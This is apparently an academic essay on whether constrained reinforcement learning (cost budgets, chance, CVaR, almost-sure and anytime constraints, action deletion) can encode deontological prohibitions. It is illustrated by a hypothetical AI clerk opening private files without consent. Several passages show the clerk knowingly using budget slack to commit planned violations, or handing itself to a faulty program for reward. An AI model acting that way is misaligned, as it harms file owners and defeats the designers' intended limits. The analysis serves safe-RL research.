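Scheffler doubts that agent-relativity solves the paradox. Deontologists think that people should respect constraints even when doing so is against their interests. He argues that to explain why, deontologists need to hold that violations are objectionable from a point of view wider than the agent's own. But then each agent's aim of avoiding its own violations seems to derive from a general objection to violations, and giving the derived aim priority is odd. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) replies that a defender of constraints need not accept any view about which states of affairs are valuable, so there may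 be no general goal for the constraint to frustrate. The mathematics of CMDPs cannot settle this dispute, because it works equally well whether the designer counts one clerk's violations or everyone's.

### The agent's own later violations

Agent-relativity doesn't settle what an agent should do when the later violations would be its own. In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) gives the example of Sylvia, who has made comparable promises to three people. Her promise to César is due now, and her promises to Asha and Beth are due next week. If she keeps her promise to César, she will break the other two, which she could otherwise keep.

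Hammerton lists four rules that would all forbid Sylvia to break a promise to stop other people from breaking theirs. They give different verdicts when all the promises are her own:

| Rule | If all three promises are due now | If César's is due now and the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Every option is wrong | Every option is wrong |
| Never break a promise if able to keep it | No verdict | No verdict |
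| Minimise one's own promise-breaking | Break one promise | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, minimise one's promise-breaking at that moment | Break one promise | Keep the promise to César |

(The second row assumes that Sylvia isn't "able" to keep her promises unless she can keep all three.)

A constraint that applies separately at each moment, as in the last row, is time-relative. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, Johnson (2019) argues that constraints are relative to time as well as to the agent. She notes that agent-relativity gives no guidance to someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. She rejects "mere agent-relativity", the view that agents may violate a constraint to minimise their own violations overall. A time-relative constraint would forbid the clerk from opening a file today even if doing so would prevent it from opening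 five next week.

A time-relative rule needs a second rule to supplement it. Suppose Sylvia could do an easy task today that would enable her to keep a promise tomorrow. A rule against breaking promises today gives her no reason to do it. In his thesis, *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) suggests adding a rule that she should minimise her own promise-breaking over time, while always giving priority to the rule about the present. Sylvia must then prepare for tomorrow, but she may not break a promise today to do so.

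Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, defends the opposite conclusion. He argues that if someone can avoid violating several rights later only by violating fewer now, they have a duty to commit the earlier violations, provided that the later rights are at least as stringent. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice.

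Time-relative constraints can make an agent's judgments inconsistent over time. In an invented case, the clerk learns on Sunday that it will have to open either one file on Monday or five on Friday. Both violations are still in the future, so Hammerton's combined rule favours opening one. On Monday, the rule forbids opening that file, although the clerk has learned nothing new. If the clerk could program itself on Sunday to open Monday's file, the rule might even require it to arrange an act that would be wrong when the time came. A defender of time-relativity could reply that arranging the violation already wrongs the file's owner, so the constraint forbids it on Sunday too, but the clerk's ranking of the two outcomes would still change overnight.

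Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, justifies constraints by the relation between the agent and its would-be victims. He argues that this explains why agents may not commit one rights violation to minimise their own total, and that it avoids the charge of excessive self-concern. On this view, the owner of Monday's file has a claim against the clerk, and can object that the clerk's expected wrongs to five other people don't entitle it to wrong her. Her objection gives a reason for Johnson's verdict that doesn't depend on Monday being special.

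The five people whose files the clerk will open on Friday have claims against it too. This is the hardest part of the example for a relational view to handle, because the clerk will wrong somebody whatever it does. Bruns (2021) describes a related "value paradox": when many people face severe harm, it seems inappropriate to care about anything except minimising that kind of harm. Anyone who gives priority to the owner of Monday's file has to explain why the others' equally strong claims don't together outweigh that person's.

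A philosopher's answer often depends on how they justify constraints. According to Hammerton's thesis, deontologists who appeal to the agent's integrity often accept that agents should minimise their own violations, while those who appeal to the victim's dignity or inviolability tend to hold that an agent must never use one victim to avoid wronging others later.

### What a cumulative cost requires

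Suppose a faulty program will make the clerk open five files without consent k steps from now. The clerk can cancel the program only with a code that is in somebody's private file. If it opens that file today, it incurs a cost of 1. If it doesn't, it will reach a state in which its only available action opens all five files, at a cost of 5. Discounted to the present, that cost is

5γᵏ

Assume that the rewards are the same either way. If the program runs at the next step and γ is 0.9, the comparison is between a cost of 1 and a cost of 4.5, and the verdict depends on the budget:

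- With a budget of 1, the clerk has to open today's file, because every other plan costs more than the budget allows.
- With a budget of 4.5 or more, it may do either. (Between 1 and 4.5, it may leave today's file closed with some probability.)
- With a budget below 1, no plan is feasible.

A budget of 1 therefore gives the verdict Cote defends, and a large budget gives the permission Johnson rejects. In this case, no budget requires the clerk to leave today's file closed. A budget of zero comes closest to the rule "never break a promise", under which every option open to Sylvia is wrong.

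Hammerton objects that such a rule provides no guidance when people need it. If Sylvia could also break all three promises, she clearly shouldn't, but a rule that forbids every option equally gives her no more reason to avoid that than any other option. An infeasible CMDP has the same defect, because it has no solution and doesn't rank the policies that exceed the budget.

When no policy can meet the budget, the training algorithm may determine what the agent does. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ while the clerk is over budget, so cost comes to dominate reward and the clerk learns to open one file instead of five. CPO's recovery steps also reduce cost. A designer who sets an impossible budget of zero to encode an absolute prohibition may therefore get an agent that minimises its own violations.

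Hammerton would not count this against the CMDP as a model of constraints. He concludes from the problem of missing advice that constraints must be maximizing rules, and that consequentialism probably explains them best. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, also favours a consequentialist account, but he defines a side constraint as one that forbids committing an act for the sake of any end, including minimising one's own acts of that kind. According to Hammerton's thesis, Nozick dismissed building such an end into a goal as "gimmicky". By Portmore's definition, a cumulative cost doesn't encode a side constraint even when it counts only the agent's own violations.

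A designer who finds Steuwer's view persuasive could use a separate cost function for each file owner, so that one person's protection doesn't depend on a total across people. With a limit of zero for each owner, opening today's file breaks one limit, and leaving it closed breaks five. There is still no feasible plan, so the designer needs a further rule to decide which limit to relax.

### The moral effect of discounting

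The answer also changes with the delay. With γ = 0.9, five violations 15 steps from now have a discounted cost of about 1.03, which is more than the cost of one violation today. At 16 steps, their cost falls to about 0.93. An agent that minimises its total cost will therefore commit one violation now to prevent the five only if they are at most 15 steps away. With a budget of exactly 1, the clerk has to open today's file if the delay is 15 steps or less, and may leave it closed if the delay is longer.

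The point at which the verdict changes depends on the discount factor and the number of later violations:

| Later violations | Discount factor | Longest delay at which they cost more than one violation now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 6 steps |
| 5 | 0.9 | 15 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 131 steps |
| 5 | 0.99 | 160 steps |

A million violations 132 steps from now count for less than one violation now. If each step lasts a second, that delay is just over two minutes.

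Discounting counts present violations for more than future ones, but it doesn't make the constraint time-relative in Johnson's sense. A time-relative constraint forbids opening today's file however far off the other five openings are, even if they are only a minute away. A discounted cost usually requires opening today's file to prevent the other five openings when they are close, and stops requiring it when they are far enough off. Where the two agree, the discounted cost gives that result because the later victims count for less in the sum, not because the person whose file the clerk would open today has a claim against its being opened.

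Discounting also lets the clerk violate more people's rights by waiting. With a total budget of 1, it can open one file now, two files seven steps from now, or five files 16 steps from now, although people's claims don't weaken in the meantime. Discounting is usually used to keep the sum finite when a process never ends, not because later violations matter less.

Removing the discount solves these problems in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Five violations then always cost five times as much as one, so an agent that minimises its cost commits one violation now to prevent five later, however far off they are. This is Cote's conclusion without the arbitrary cut-off at 15 steps, and it makes the CMDP even less like a time-relative constraint.

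Under the usual form of discounting, a clerk that compares only the cost of Monday's violation with the cost of Friday's five will rank them the same way on Sunday as on Monday. On Sunday, both costs are discounted by one extra day, so the larger cost stays larger. But a budget can still make the best choice in one state depend on events elsewhere, as Haviv's example showed.

### If the agent can still refrain

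So far, the later violations have been unavoidable. If the clerk can leave today's file closed and also leave the other five closed later, it can avoid all six violations. A CMDP optimises the whole policy, so the clerk chooses its later acts rather than only predicting them. With a budget of zero, it must choose the plan with no violations, and no conflict arises. With a positive budget, it might still open some files for the reward, but it doesn't need to open one to prevent itself from opening others.

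Schuessler gives the same answer when asked whether someone may torture one person to stop themselves from torturing many later. A free agent can refrain both now and later, so anyone who poses the dilemma must explain why the agent can't refrain later. If the agent will be mad or under someone else's control by then, Schuessler holds that it won't be accountable for what it does. In the case of control, the controller is accountable for the later acts.

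A designer could copy this idea by assigning a cost of zero to anything the clerk does in a state where it has no choice. The clerk would then leave today's file closed, because the five later openings would add nothing to its total cost. But if opening files brings reward, the clerk can gain reward by putting itself under the control of the faulty program. The designer would have to attach a cost to giving up control and foresee all the ways the clerk could do it.

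During training, the agent may not yet reliably avoid later violations. Suppose the clerk's current policy opens all five files tomorrow with probability 0.5, and opening one file today would keep it from facing that choice. Leaving today's file closed has an expected cost of 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.25, compared with 1 for opening it. Methods such as CPO evaluate each act by what the current policy would do afterwards, so they estimate that opening today's file reduces cost. Until the probability of opening the five files falls below about 22%, the updates that reduce cost push the clerk towards today's violation as well as away from tomorrow's. If it learns to open today's file almost every time, it will seldom reach tomorrow's choice, and so will get little practice at refraining.

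### Costs on acts and costs on deaths

The faulty program made the clerk itself open the files. In other cases, the agent has already acted, but the harm has not yet happened. Suppose an agent has planted a bomb that will kill five people at the next step, and the only way to stop it is to kill one innocent person now. The agent has already incurred the costs of planting the bomb and must now decide whether to kill the one person.

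Killing the one person adds a cost of 1 under all the cost functions in this table. The cost of refusing depends on what the designer has chosen to count:

| What the designer counts | Cost of refusing if the agent planted the bomb | Cost of refusing if someone else planted it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's acts of killing and planting bombs | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths that the agent causes | 4.5 | 0 |
| All deaths | 4.5 | 4.5 |

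If costs attach to the agent's acts, a budget of zero from this point on forbids the killing, and the agent can comply by refusing. If costs attach to deaths that the agent causes, a budget of 1 requires it to kill the one person when the bomb is its own, but not when the bomb is someone else's. If the designer counts all deaths, the same budget requires the killing in both cases. (To count only deaths that the agent causes, the state has to include a record of who planted the bomb, because costs in a CMDP depend only on the current state and action.)

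A technical description could call any of the three cost functions "a cost for killing". In ordinary cases, such as shooting someone, the death follows the act so closely that the designer might not notice the difference between them, and a test that covered only those cases would not reveal it.

Hammerton's example of a computer program lends some support to counting acts. Someone sets up a program to steal money from another person's account and can't deactivate it. Hammerton thinks the wrong occurs when the person sets up the program, because they could admit their guilt and be forgiven before it takes any money. If the agent likewise does wrong when it plants the bomb, it makes sense to attach the cost to the planting. But Hammerton uses the example to defend rules that minimise an agent's own violations, so he can say that planting the bomb was wrong and that the agent should now do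 whatever leaves it with the fewest killings.

Counting only acts also has awkward results. In another case from Hammerton's thesis, Carlo is throwing a grenade into a crowd when he realises that he is doing wrong. It is too late to stop, but he can flick his wrist to the left and kill one person, or to the right and kill two. If the cost attaches to throwing a grenade, he incurs the same cost either way and has no reason to spare the second person. Similarly, an agent that has already planted a bomb has no reason to defuse it, even if it could do so harmlessly by pressing a button.

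The designer might try to fix this with a credit. If planting the bomb costs 5, a cost of −5 for defusing it would give the agent a strong reason to press the button. But if the agent could defuse the bomb only by killing one person, killing would have a net cost of 1 − 5, or −4, and refusing would have a cost of 0, so the credit would again make killing the lower-cost option. To encourage the agent to press the button without encouraging it to kill, the designer would have to withhold the credit whenever the agent defuses the bomb by killing someone.

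## Which stricter constraints amount to a prohibition, and what do they cost?

A cost budget amounts to a prohibition if the designer sets it to zero and gives no act a negative cost. Expected total cost is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Without negative costs, no term can offset another, so the sum is zero only if every violation has a probability of zero.

A clerk with a budget of zero therefore never opens a file without consent in any situation that could arise. Under a budget of 0.1 it opened every one of its rare medical records, but a budget of zero protects those records as well as any other file. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that three requirements are equivalent when each cost is either 0 or 1: that the expected total is zero, that the total is zero with probability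 one, and that the chance of a violation is zero at every step.

A budget of zero works as a prohibition only if it limits a total. The total can be discounted, because late violations count for less but still count. A zero limit on the long-run average allows violations to continue forever. For example, a clerk that opens the first file, the tenth, the hundredth, the thousandth and so on never stops opening files, yet its average cost per request approaches zero.

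A fixed penalty above 4 also keeps the file closed when the gain is 4, but not when the gain exceeds the penalty. Castellano and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty matches the zero budget in every problem.

A Lagrangian method also behaves differently when the budget is zero. Cost can't be below the budget, so the multiplier λ never falls. With the numbers from the earlier six-update cycle, λ rises from 3 to 5 and then to 6. The clerk stops opening files at the third update and doesn't start again, because λ stays at 6. If the policy were a neural network that always left some small chance of a violation, λ would instead keep rising for as long as training lasted.

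### What goes missing at zero

Many proofs that a learning algorithm will find a good policy rely on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. Yu and colleagues still assume it in 2026. The Slater constant, ζ, is the budget minus the lowest expected cost of any policy. If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, no policy can have an expected cost below the budget, so the condition fails.

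One use of the condition is to limit how high the price has to go. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the bound

λ* ≤ (best reward within the budget − reward of a strictly safe policy) / slack

where the slack is the distance between the safe policy's cost and the budget. For a single request and a budget of 0.1, the best reward is 6.4, and a clerk that always waits earns 6 with a slack of 0.1. The bound is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, which is exactly the right price. At a budget of zero the slack is zero and the formula gives no bound. Every price from 4 upwards is then optimal.

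The condition also leaves room for a safety margin. A learner has to estimate costs from experience, so if it aims exactly at the budget, it may end up slightly over. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) deals with this by training for a slightly tighter budget, with a margin smaller than the slack. A clerk with a budget of 0.1 could train for 0.08, but one with a budget of zero would have to train for a negative budget, which it can't meet.

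Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measured how much harder learning becomes as the slack shrinks. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs but has to discover from a simulator where its actions lead. If the learner may exceed the budget by a small amount ε, and may fall short of the best reward by the same amount, the number of samples it needs grows as

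SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

for S states and A actions, which is no more than an ordinary MDP requires. If the learner may not exceed the budget at all, the number grows as

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, strict compliance takes 1 / ((1 − γ)² ζ²) times as many samples as approximate compliance, where γ is the discount factor and ζ is the slack. With γ = 0.9, that is about 100 times as many for a slack of 1 and about 10,000 times as many for a slack of 0.1. The slack is squared because the learner needs a margin proportional to it, and halving the error in an estimate takes four times as much data.

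Other results agree. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within its limits in every episode with high probability and bring its average loss of reward down to zero, even in very simple problems. The usual remedy is to give the learner a "do-nothing" policy that is strictly within the limits, and *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) relies on a known policy of this kind. For the clerk, waiting for consent is such a policy when the budget is 0.1, but not when it is zero, because waiting then meets the limit exactly. For algorithms that learn only from recorded data, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) finds that Slater's condition is necessary for any guarantee of zero violation.

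In this literature, however, "zero violation" usually means that expected cost is within the budget, so a clerk that opens exactly one file in ten under a budget of 0.1 has zero violation. The results therefore show that it is hard to meet an average exactly, not that it is hard to refrain from an act.

Refraining entirely can be easier to learn than keeping violations under a limit, because a single violation is enough to show that an action is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues begin with a learner that tries out slot machines, some of which cause damage part of the time. For the clerk, the machines would be procedures for answering requests, some of which occasionally open a private file. The clerk drops a procedure the first time this happens, so it never drops a safe one by mistake. A procedure that opens a file in 1% of uses lasts 100 uses on average. If the clerk may instead use any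 procedure that opens files in less than 5% of uses, it has to estimate each rate. It may then drop some procedures that are under the limit, and it may never reach a decision on those just under it.

For MDPs, Castellano and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies every unsafe action after a finite expected number of samples. But it learns by observing violations, so the clerk will open real people's files during training unless the training uses invented ones. A designer who can say in advance which acts are forbidden and where they lead doesn't need to estimate costs, and with a finite number of states, linear programming still finds the best policy at a budget of zero.

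### Limits on the chance and severity of violations

Suppose a designer finds a budget of zero too strict but wants more protection than a limit on the average gives. The clerk now handles ten requests a day, without discounting. It earns 60 on a day when it always waits, and 4 more for each file it opens. An expected-cost budget of one file a day raises its average to 64. The clerk can meet this budget by opening one file every day or by opening all ten on one day in ten.

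A chance constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds some amount. Suppose the clerk may have at most a 10% chance per day of opening one or more files without consent. The best policy opens no files on nine days out of ten and all ten files on the other. Once the clerk has opened one file, the day already counts as a violation, so opening the other nine does not raise the probability, and the constraint gives their owners no protection that day.

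An expected-cost budget can guarantee a chance constraint, thanks to Markov's inequality. If N is the number of files the clerk opens in a day, then

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

because every day with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of any violation at 1% a day. If the clerk uses that whole chance every day, independently, it has about a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year. The inequality also needs an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.9, a violation 44 steps from now has a discounted cost just under 0.01, so a clerk could be certain to commit it and still keep to the budget.

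Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use similar reasoning to find a penalty that enforces a chance constraint. They add the cost so far to the state and penalise an episode in proportion to its total cost, but only if that total exceeds an allowance. The penalty per unit of cost has to be at least

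(best reward without limits − best reward if no episode exceeds the allowance) / (permitted chance × allowance)

Suppose the clerk may open more than one file on at most 1% of days. The formula gives a penalty of (100 − 64) / (0.01 × 1), or 3,600. Any penalty above 3.6 would be enough in this example, so the formula is safe but can give a much larger penalty than necessary. The penalty depends on the rewards, so the designer has to recalculate it if the rewards for breaking the constraint grow.

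Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at how bad the bad days are. It is the average cost of the worst share of outcomes. For the worst tenth it equals

the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, N − ν)] / 0.1

The clerk that opens all ten files on one day in ten has a CVaR of 10, while the clerk that opens one file every day has a CVaR of 1. With a CVaR limit of 1, the best policy is to open exactly one file a day, because the average of the worst days can't be lower than the average of all days, and the two are equal only if every day is the same. The limit therefore prevents days when the clerk opens many files, but the best policy under it still includes a violation every day.

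### Limits that hold on every course of events

A sample-path constraint requires the long-run average cost to stay within a limit with probability one. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin on its first day and afterwards opens either 20% of files or none, depending on the result. This policy meets a 10% limit on the expected average, but a sample-path limit of 10% would rule it out because the clerk has a one-half chance of opening 20% of files. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), Ross and Varadarajan find that the two kinds of limit permit different policies in many problems.

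A sample-path constraint applies the limit to each branch separately instead of averaging over branches, so the clerk's conduct in one office no longer depends on a faulty system in another. If some policy meets the limit and the agent can get from any state to any other, a policy that depends only on the current state can come as close as desired to the best reward. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* extends the result to other finite problems. But a clerk that opens every tenth file still meets a limit of 10%, and any finite number of violations has no effect on a long-run average.

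An almost-sure constraint on total cost counts those violations, because it requires the total to stay within the budget on every course of events that has a positive probability. If the budget is above zero, the agent may still commit violations up to the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can repeatedly go left, which brings both reward and damage, or go right and end the episode. With a damage limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Under an expected limit of 5, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time, and about a third of its episodes contain more than five units of damage. The stricter constraint makes the amount of damage predictable but doesn't lower the average, which is five in both cases.

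The clerk's day shows the same pattern. Each of these limits permits an average of one opened file a day and an average reward of 64:

| Limit | What the best policy does | Most files opened in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number at most 1 | Any mixture of days that averages 1 | Up to 10 |
| At most a 10% chance of opening any | Opens all ten on one day in ten | 10 |
| Average of the worst tenth of days at most 1 | Opens one file every day | 1 |
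| Never more than 1 | Opens one file every day | 1 |

If the limit is zero and no cost is negative, constraints on the average, the chance of any violation, the CVaR and the total in every run all forbid the same acts. Replacing a constraint on the average with a guarantee changes how the clerk distributes its violations, but only lowering the limit to zero removes them.

To keep a total within a positive limit, an agent has to track its accumulated cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls with every cost, and the agent incurs an infinite penalty if the budget drops below zero. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the enlarged problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that any solution whose total penalty is finite stays within the budget with probability one.

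Sootla and colleagues used a large finite penalty because a computer can't train with an infinite one. In one task, a penalty of 100 left fewer episodes over the limit than a penalty of zero, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 left more, probably because such large penalties disrupted the training. In simple pendulum tasks, all the test episodes stayed within the limit. This is good evidence of improvement over CPO and Lagrangian methods, which exceeded the limit in some episodes, but it doesn't prove that the policies always stay within it. Each policy was tested on 100 episodes, and a policy that exceeds the limit in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row.

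In a more complex robot task, a few episodes exceeded the limit. They also tried a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes as an approximation, but a significant number of episodes still went over the budget. The 2026 comparison by Tomilin and colleagues was much less favourable to Sauté RL, since the version they trained met even an average budget in only a quarter of their test settings. "Probability one" describes the exact solution, which a trained network may not find.

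### Credits, timing and allowances

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment, with probability one. This matters when costs can be negative, as in their example of a car that can refuel on the way. A route that ends with fuel in the tank is useless if the car runs out halfway, because a car "cannot run on expected or future gas".

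Suppose again that encrypting a file has a cost of −0.1 and that the budget is zero. If only the final total matters, the clerk can open a file in the morning and encrypt ten in the afternoon. An anytime constraint forbids this, but the clerk can still encrypt ten files first and then open the eleventh. Gan and Mandal's limit on expected future cost forbids the second sequence but allows the first, so neither constraint is a prohibition if the designer uses credits.

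McMahan and Zhu show how to turn an anytime constraint into an ordinary MDP:

1. Start with the first state and a running total of zero.
2. List the actions that can't take the total over the budget, whatever happens next, and remove the others.
3. Add every combination of next state and new total that the remaining actions can produce, and repeat step 2 for each of them.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the enlarged problem.

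With an allowance of one file a day, the clerk can open a file while its running total is zero. Once the total is one, the clerk can only wait. The best policy never has to randomise, unlike under an expected-cost constraint, so the operator can explain each decision using the state and the running total.

The explanation may not satisfy a file owner. Suppose two requests remain in the day, the clerk hasn't used its allowance, and half of all requests bring a gain of 20 and half bring 4. If the first remaining request brings only 4, the clerk waits, because using the allowance on the last request brings an average gain of 12. It opens the last file whatever the gain. A person whose file would bring 4 is therefore safe only if her file doesn't come up last.

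The best policy under a guarantee with a positive allowance can also be hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding it is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Here each item is a violation, its value is the reward it brings, and its weight is its cost, so the agent has to find the set of violations that brings the most reward within the budget.

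With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard in general. Small changes to a limit can also have large effects. If the clerk's allowance falls from 1 to 0.99, the clerk can't open any file, and its daily reward drops from 64 to 60. Under an expected-cost constraint, the same change would lower its average reward by only 0.04.

These results don't make prohibitions hard to compute. If every violation has a cost of 1, the running total can take only a few values, so the enlarged MDP stays small. With a budget of zero and no credits, the agent only has to identify and avoid unsafe actions. The difficulty comes from deciding which violations are most worth committing when some are allowed.

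McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient algorithm for many kinds of constraint, provided the agent may exceed its budget by a small ε. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget limits the actual total, an excess of 0.01 permits no extra violation, because the clerk can't open a hundredth of a file. If the budget limits the expected total, the same excess permits a 1% chance of opening a file.

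### Limiting or removing each act

A state-wise constraint sets a limit at each state or step instead of on a total. In its strictest form, it limits the actual cost of every act. If opening a file costs 1 and the limit is zero, the clerk may not open any file. Credits can't change this, because the limit applies to each act's cost separately. A designer could therefore safely reward encryption with negative costs under this limit.

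A looser form limits expected future cost from every state. Like a separate budget for each kind of request, it still lets the clerk open some medical records if the limit is above zero. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) enforces this kind of limit with a separate multiplier for each state. If no policy can meet the limit from a given state, training pushes that state's multiplier towards infinity. The designer can then identify those states, which wouldn't be possible with a single multiplier for the whole problem.

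Lexicographic priority sets no limit on expected cost. The agent compares policies by their expected cost and considers reward only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if the first letters match. If some policy has no violations, the agent behaves as it would with a budget of zero. If every policy has some, the agent picks one with the fewest expected violations, whereas a budget of zero would rule out every policy. But when a faulty program will make the clerk open five files later unless the clerk opens one today, lexicographic priority requires the clerk to open the one today. It also lets the slightest reduction in the chance of a violation outweigh any amount of reward.

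The remaining option is to delete the forbidden act from the list of available actions. The clerk can then never open today's file, even to prevent itself from opening five others. Johnson and Steuwer defend this verdict.

A budget of zero can rule out more than deleting the forbidden act does. Castellano and colleagues describe the policies that meet a zero budget as those that never take an unsafe action, and they also count an action as unsafe if it could lead to a state where a violation is unavoidable. Leaving today's file closed leads to such a state, so it is unsafe too, and the clerk has no safe action left. Deleting only the forbidden act avoids this problem because it restricts what the clerk does now without requiring the clerk to guarantee what happens later.

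The table shows how each formulation does on the five tests for a side constraint, assuming that no cost is negative. The faulty program is the test case for whether the agent may commit one violation to prevent others. "In part" means that larger gains don't increase the permitted amount of violation but can affect which violations the agent commits.

| Constraint | Forbids each act | Rules out offsetting | Holds whatever the gain | Forbids one violation to prevent five | Attaches to acts |
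|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 1 | No | No | In part | No | If costs do |
| At most a 10% chance of any violation | No | No | In part | No verdict | If costs do |
| CVaR at most 1 | No | No | In part | No | If costs do |
| Sample-path average at most 10% | No | No | In part | No | If costs do |
| Almost-sure or anytime total at most 1 | No | No | In part | No | If costs do |
| Expected, almost-sure or anytime total of zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No verdict | If costs do |
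| Limit of zero on each act's cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No verdict | If costs do |
| Lexicographic priority | If violations are avoidable | Yes | Yes | No | If costs do |
| Deleting the act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deletion passes every test, but it gives the clerk no reason to prevent later violations. Deleting "open today's file" wouldn't encourage the clerk to uninstall the faulty program, even if it could do so harmlessly. A designer could add a penalty for later violations that the clerk couldn't otherwise avoid. The clerk would then uninstall the program if it could, but it still couldn't open today's file to stop the program. This resembles Hammerton's suggestion that an agent should minimise its own violations over time while giving priority to the rule about the present.

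Deletion can also accommodate threshold deontology. An MDP can have a different list of actions in each state, so the designer can allow "open the file" only in states where enough is at stake. Unlike a budget, this exception doesn't depend on how often high stakes arise or how many files the clerk has already opened. But the state has to include the stakes, and the designer has to decide in advance how high they must be.

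The designer also has to recognise the forbidden act on the list of actions. This is easy if one of the clerk's actions is "open the file without consent". It is harder for a robot whose actions are small joint movements, because the same movement may be harmless in one place and injure somebody in another. If every available movement carries some risk of injury, deleting the risky ones leaves the robot with no actions, and no policy can meet a budget of zero.

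## Does uncertainty justify a budget above zero?

Uncertainty gives a designer good reason to accept some risk of a violation, but a budget above zero also permits violations that the agent plans in advance. So far, the clerk has always known whether it had the owner's consent. Agents often can't tell whether an act is forbidden until they have done it, and a rule that allows no risk of a violation may forbid everything they could do.

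### When every act carries some risk

Suppose the clerk relies on a register of consents, and one entry in a thousand is wrong. Whenever it opens a file that the register marks as cleared, there is a 0.1% chance that the owner never consented. Waiting is also risky, because the clerk then has to write to the owner, and one letter in ten thousand goes to the wrong address and reveals what is in the file. If the designer counts both mistakes as violations, every policy has an expected cost above zero, so no policy satisfies a budget of zero.

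Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible even though the driver might hit and kill a pedestrian. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so a ban on any risk of promise-breaking would make every act wrong. A ban that applied only when a violation was certain would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to limit the probability of a violation to some value between zero and one.

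A defender of the cost budget can say that d is this limit. Since each violation costs 1, the expected cost of a single act equals the probability that it is a violation. A budget of 0.001 lets the clerk take a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation. On this reading, the designer doesn't give the clerk permission to read private files, just as a licensing authority doesn't give drivers permission to run people over.

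An absolutist has to accept some version of this argument. But unavoidable risk justifies only the smallest budget that some policy can meet. Here that is 0.0001 per request, which the clerk can meet by always waiting. To tolerate 0.001, the designer also has to claim that a prompt answer is worth a slightly larger risk, as most people would say about the drive to the airport. A budget of 0.1, or the 25 unsafe steps per episode that robot benchmarks allow, is much harder to justify on these grounds unless the agent has no safer way to do its work.

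### Risking a violation and planning one

Now suppose that one entry in ten is wrong, and compare two clerks that each handle one request. An uncertain clerk finds the owner's consent in the register and opens the file. A lottery clerk knows that the owner has not consented, draws a number from one to ten, and opens the file if it draws a one. For each of them,

expected cost = (chance of choosing to open) × (chance that opening is a violation)

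The expected cost is 1 × 0.1 for the uncertain clerk and 0.1 × 1 for the lottery clerk. An expected-cost constraint limits only the product, so a budget of 0.1 permits both policies. The lottery clerk is following the randomised policy that was optimal for a single request under this budget.

The two clerks differ in what they know when they open a file. The lottery clerk's uncertainty ends with the draw, so it opens a file knowing that it has no consent, whereas the uncertain clerk never knowingly opens one without consent. Before either clerk acts, the owner might still see no difference, since each exposes her to a one-in-ten chance of an intrusion. If she complained afterwards, the uncertain clerk's operator could show her the entry in the register, but the lottery clerk's operator could only tell her the result of the draw.

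Reading d as a limit on risk therefore justifies only the uncertain clerk's behaviour, but a single agent may behave in both ways. From here on, we ignore the misdirected letters. Suppose the register shows consent for half of all requests, the budget is 0.1 per request, and opening a file always gains 4 more than waiting. Opening every file with a recorded consent has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The best policy uses the other 0.05 to open one in ten of the remaining files, even though the clerk knows their owners have not consented.

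The employer then corrects the register until only one entry in fifty is wrong. Accidental violations fall from 0.05 to 0.01 per request, which leaves 0.09 of the budget for deliberate ones. Under the best policy, the clerk now knowingly opens 18% of the files that lack consent, up from 10%. The more accurate register leaves the total rate of violations unchanged but replaces most of the accidental ones with deliberate ones.

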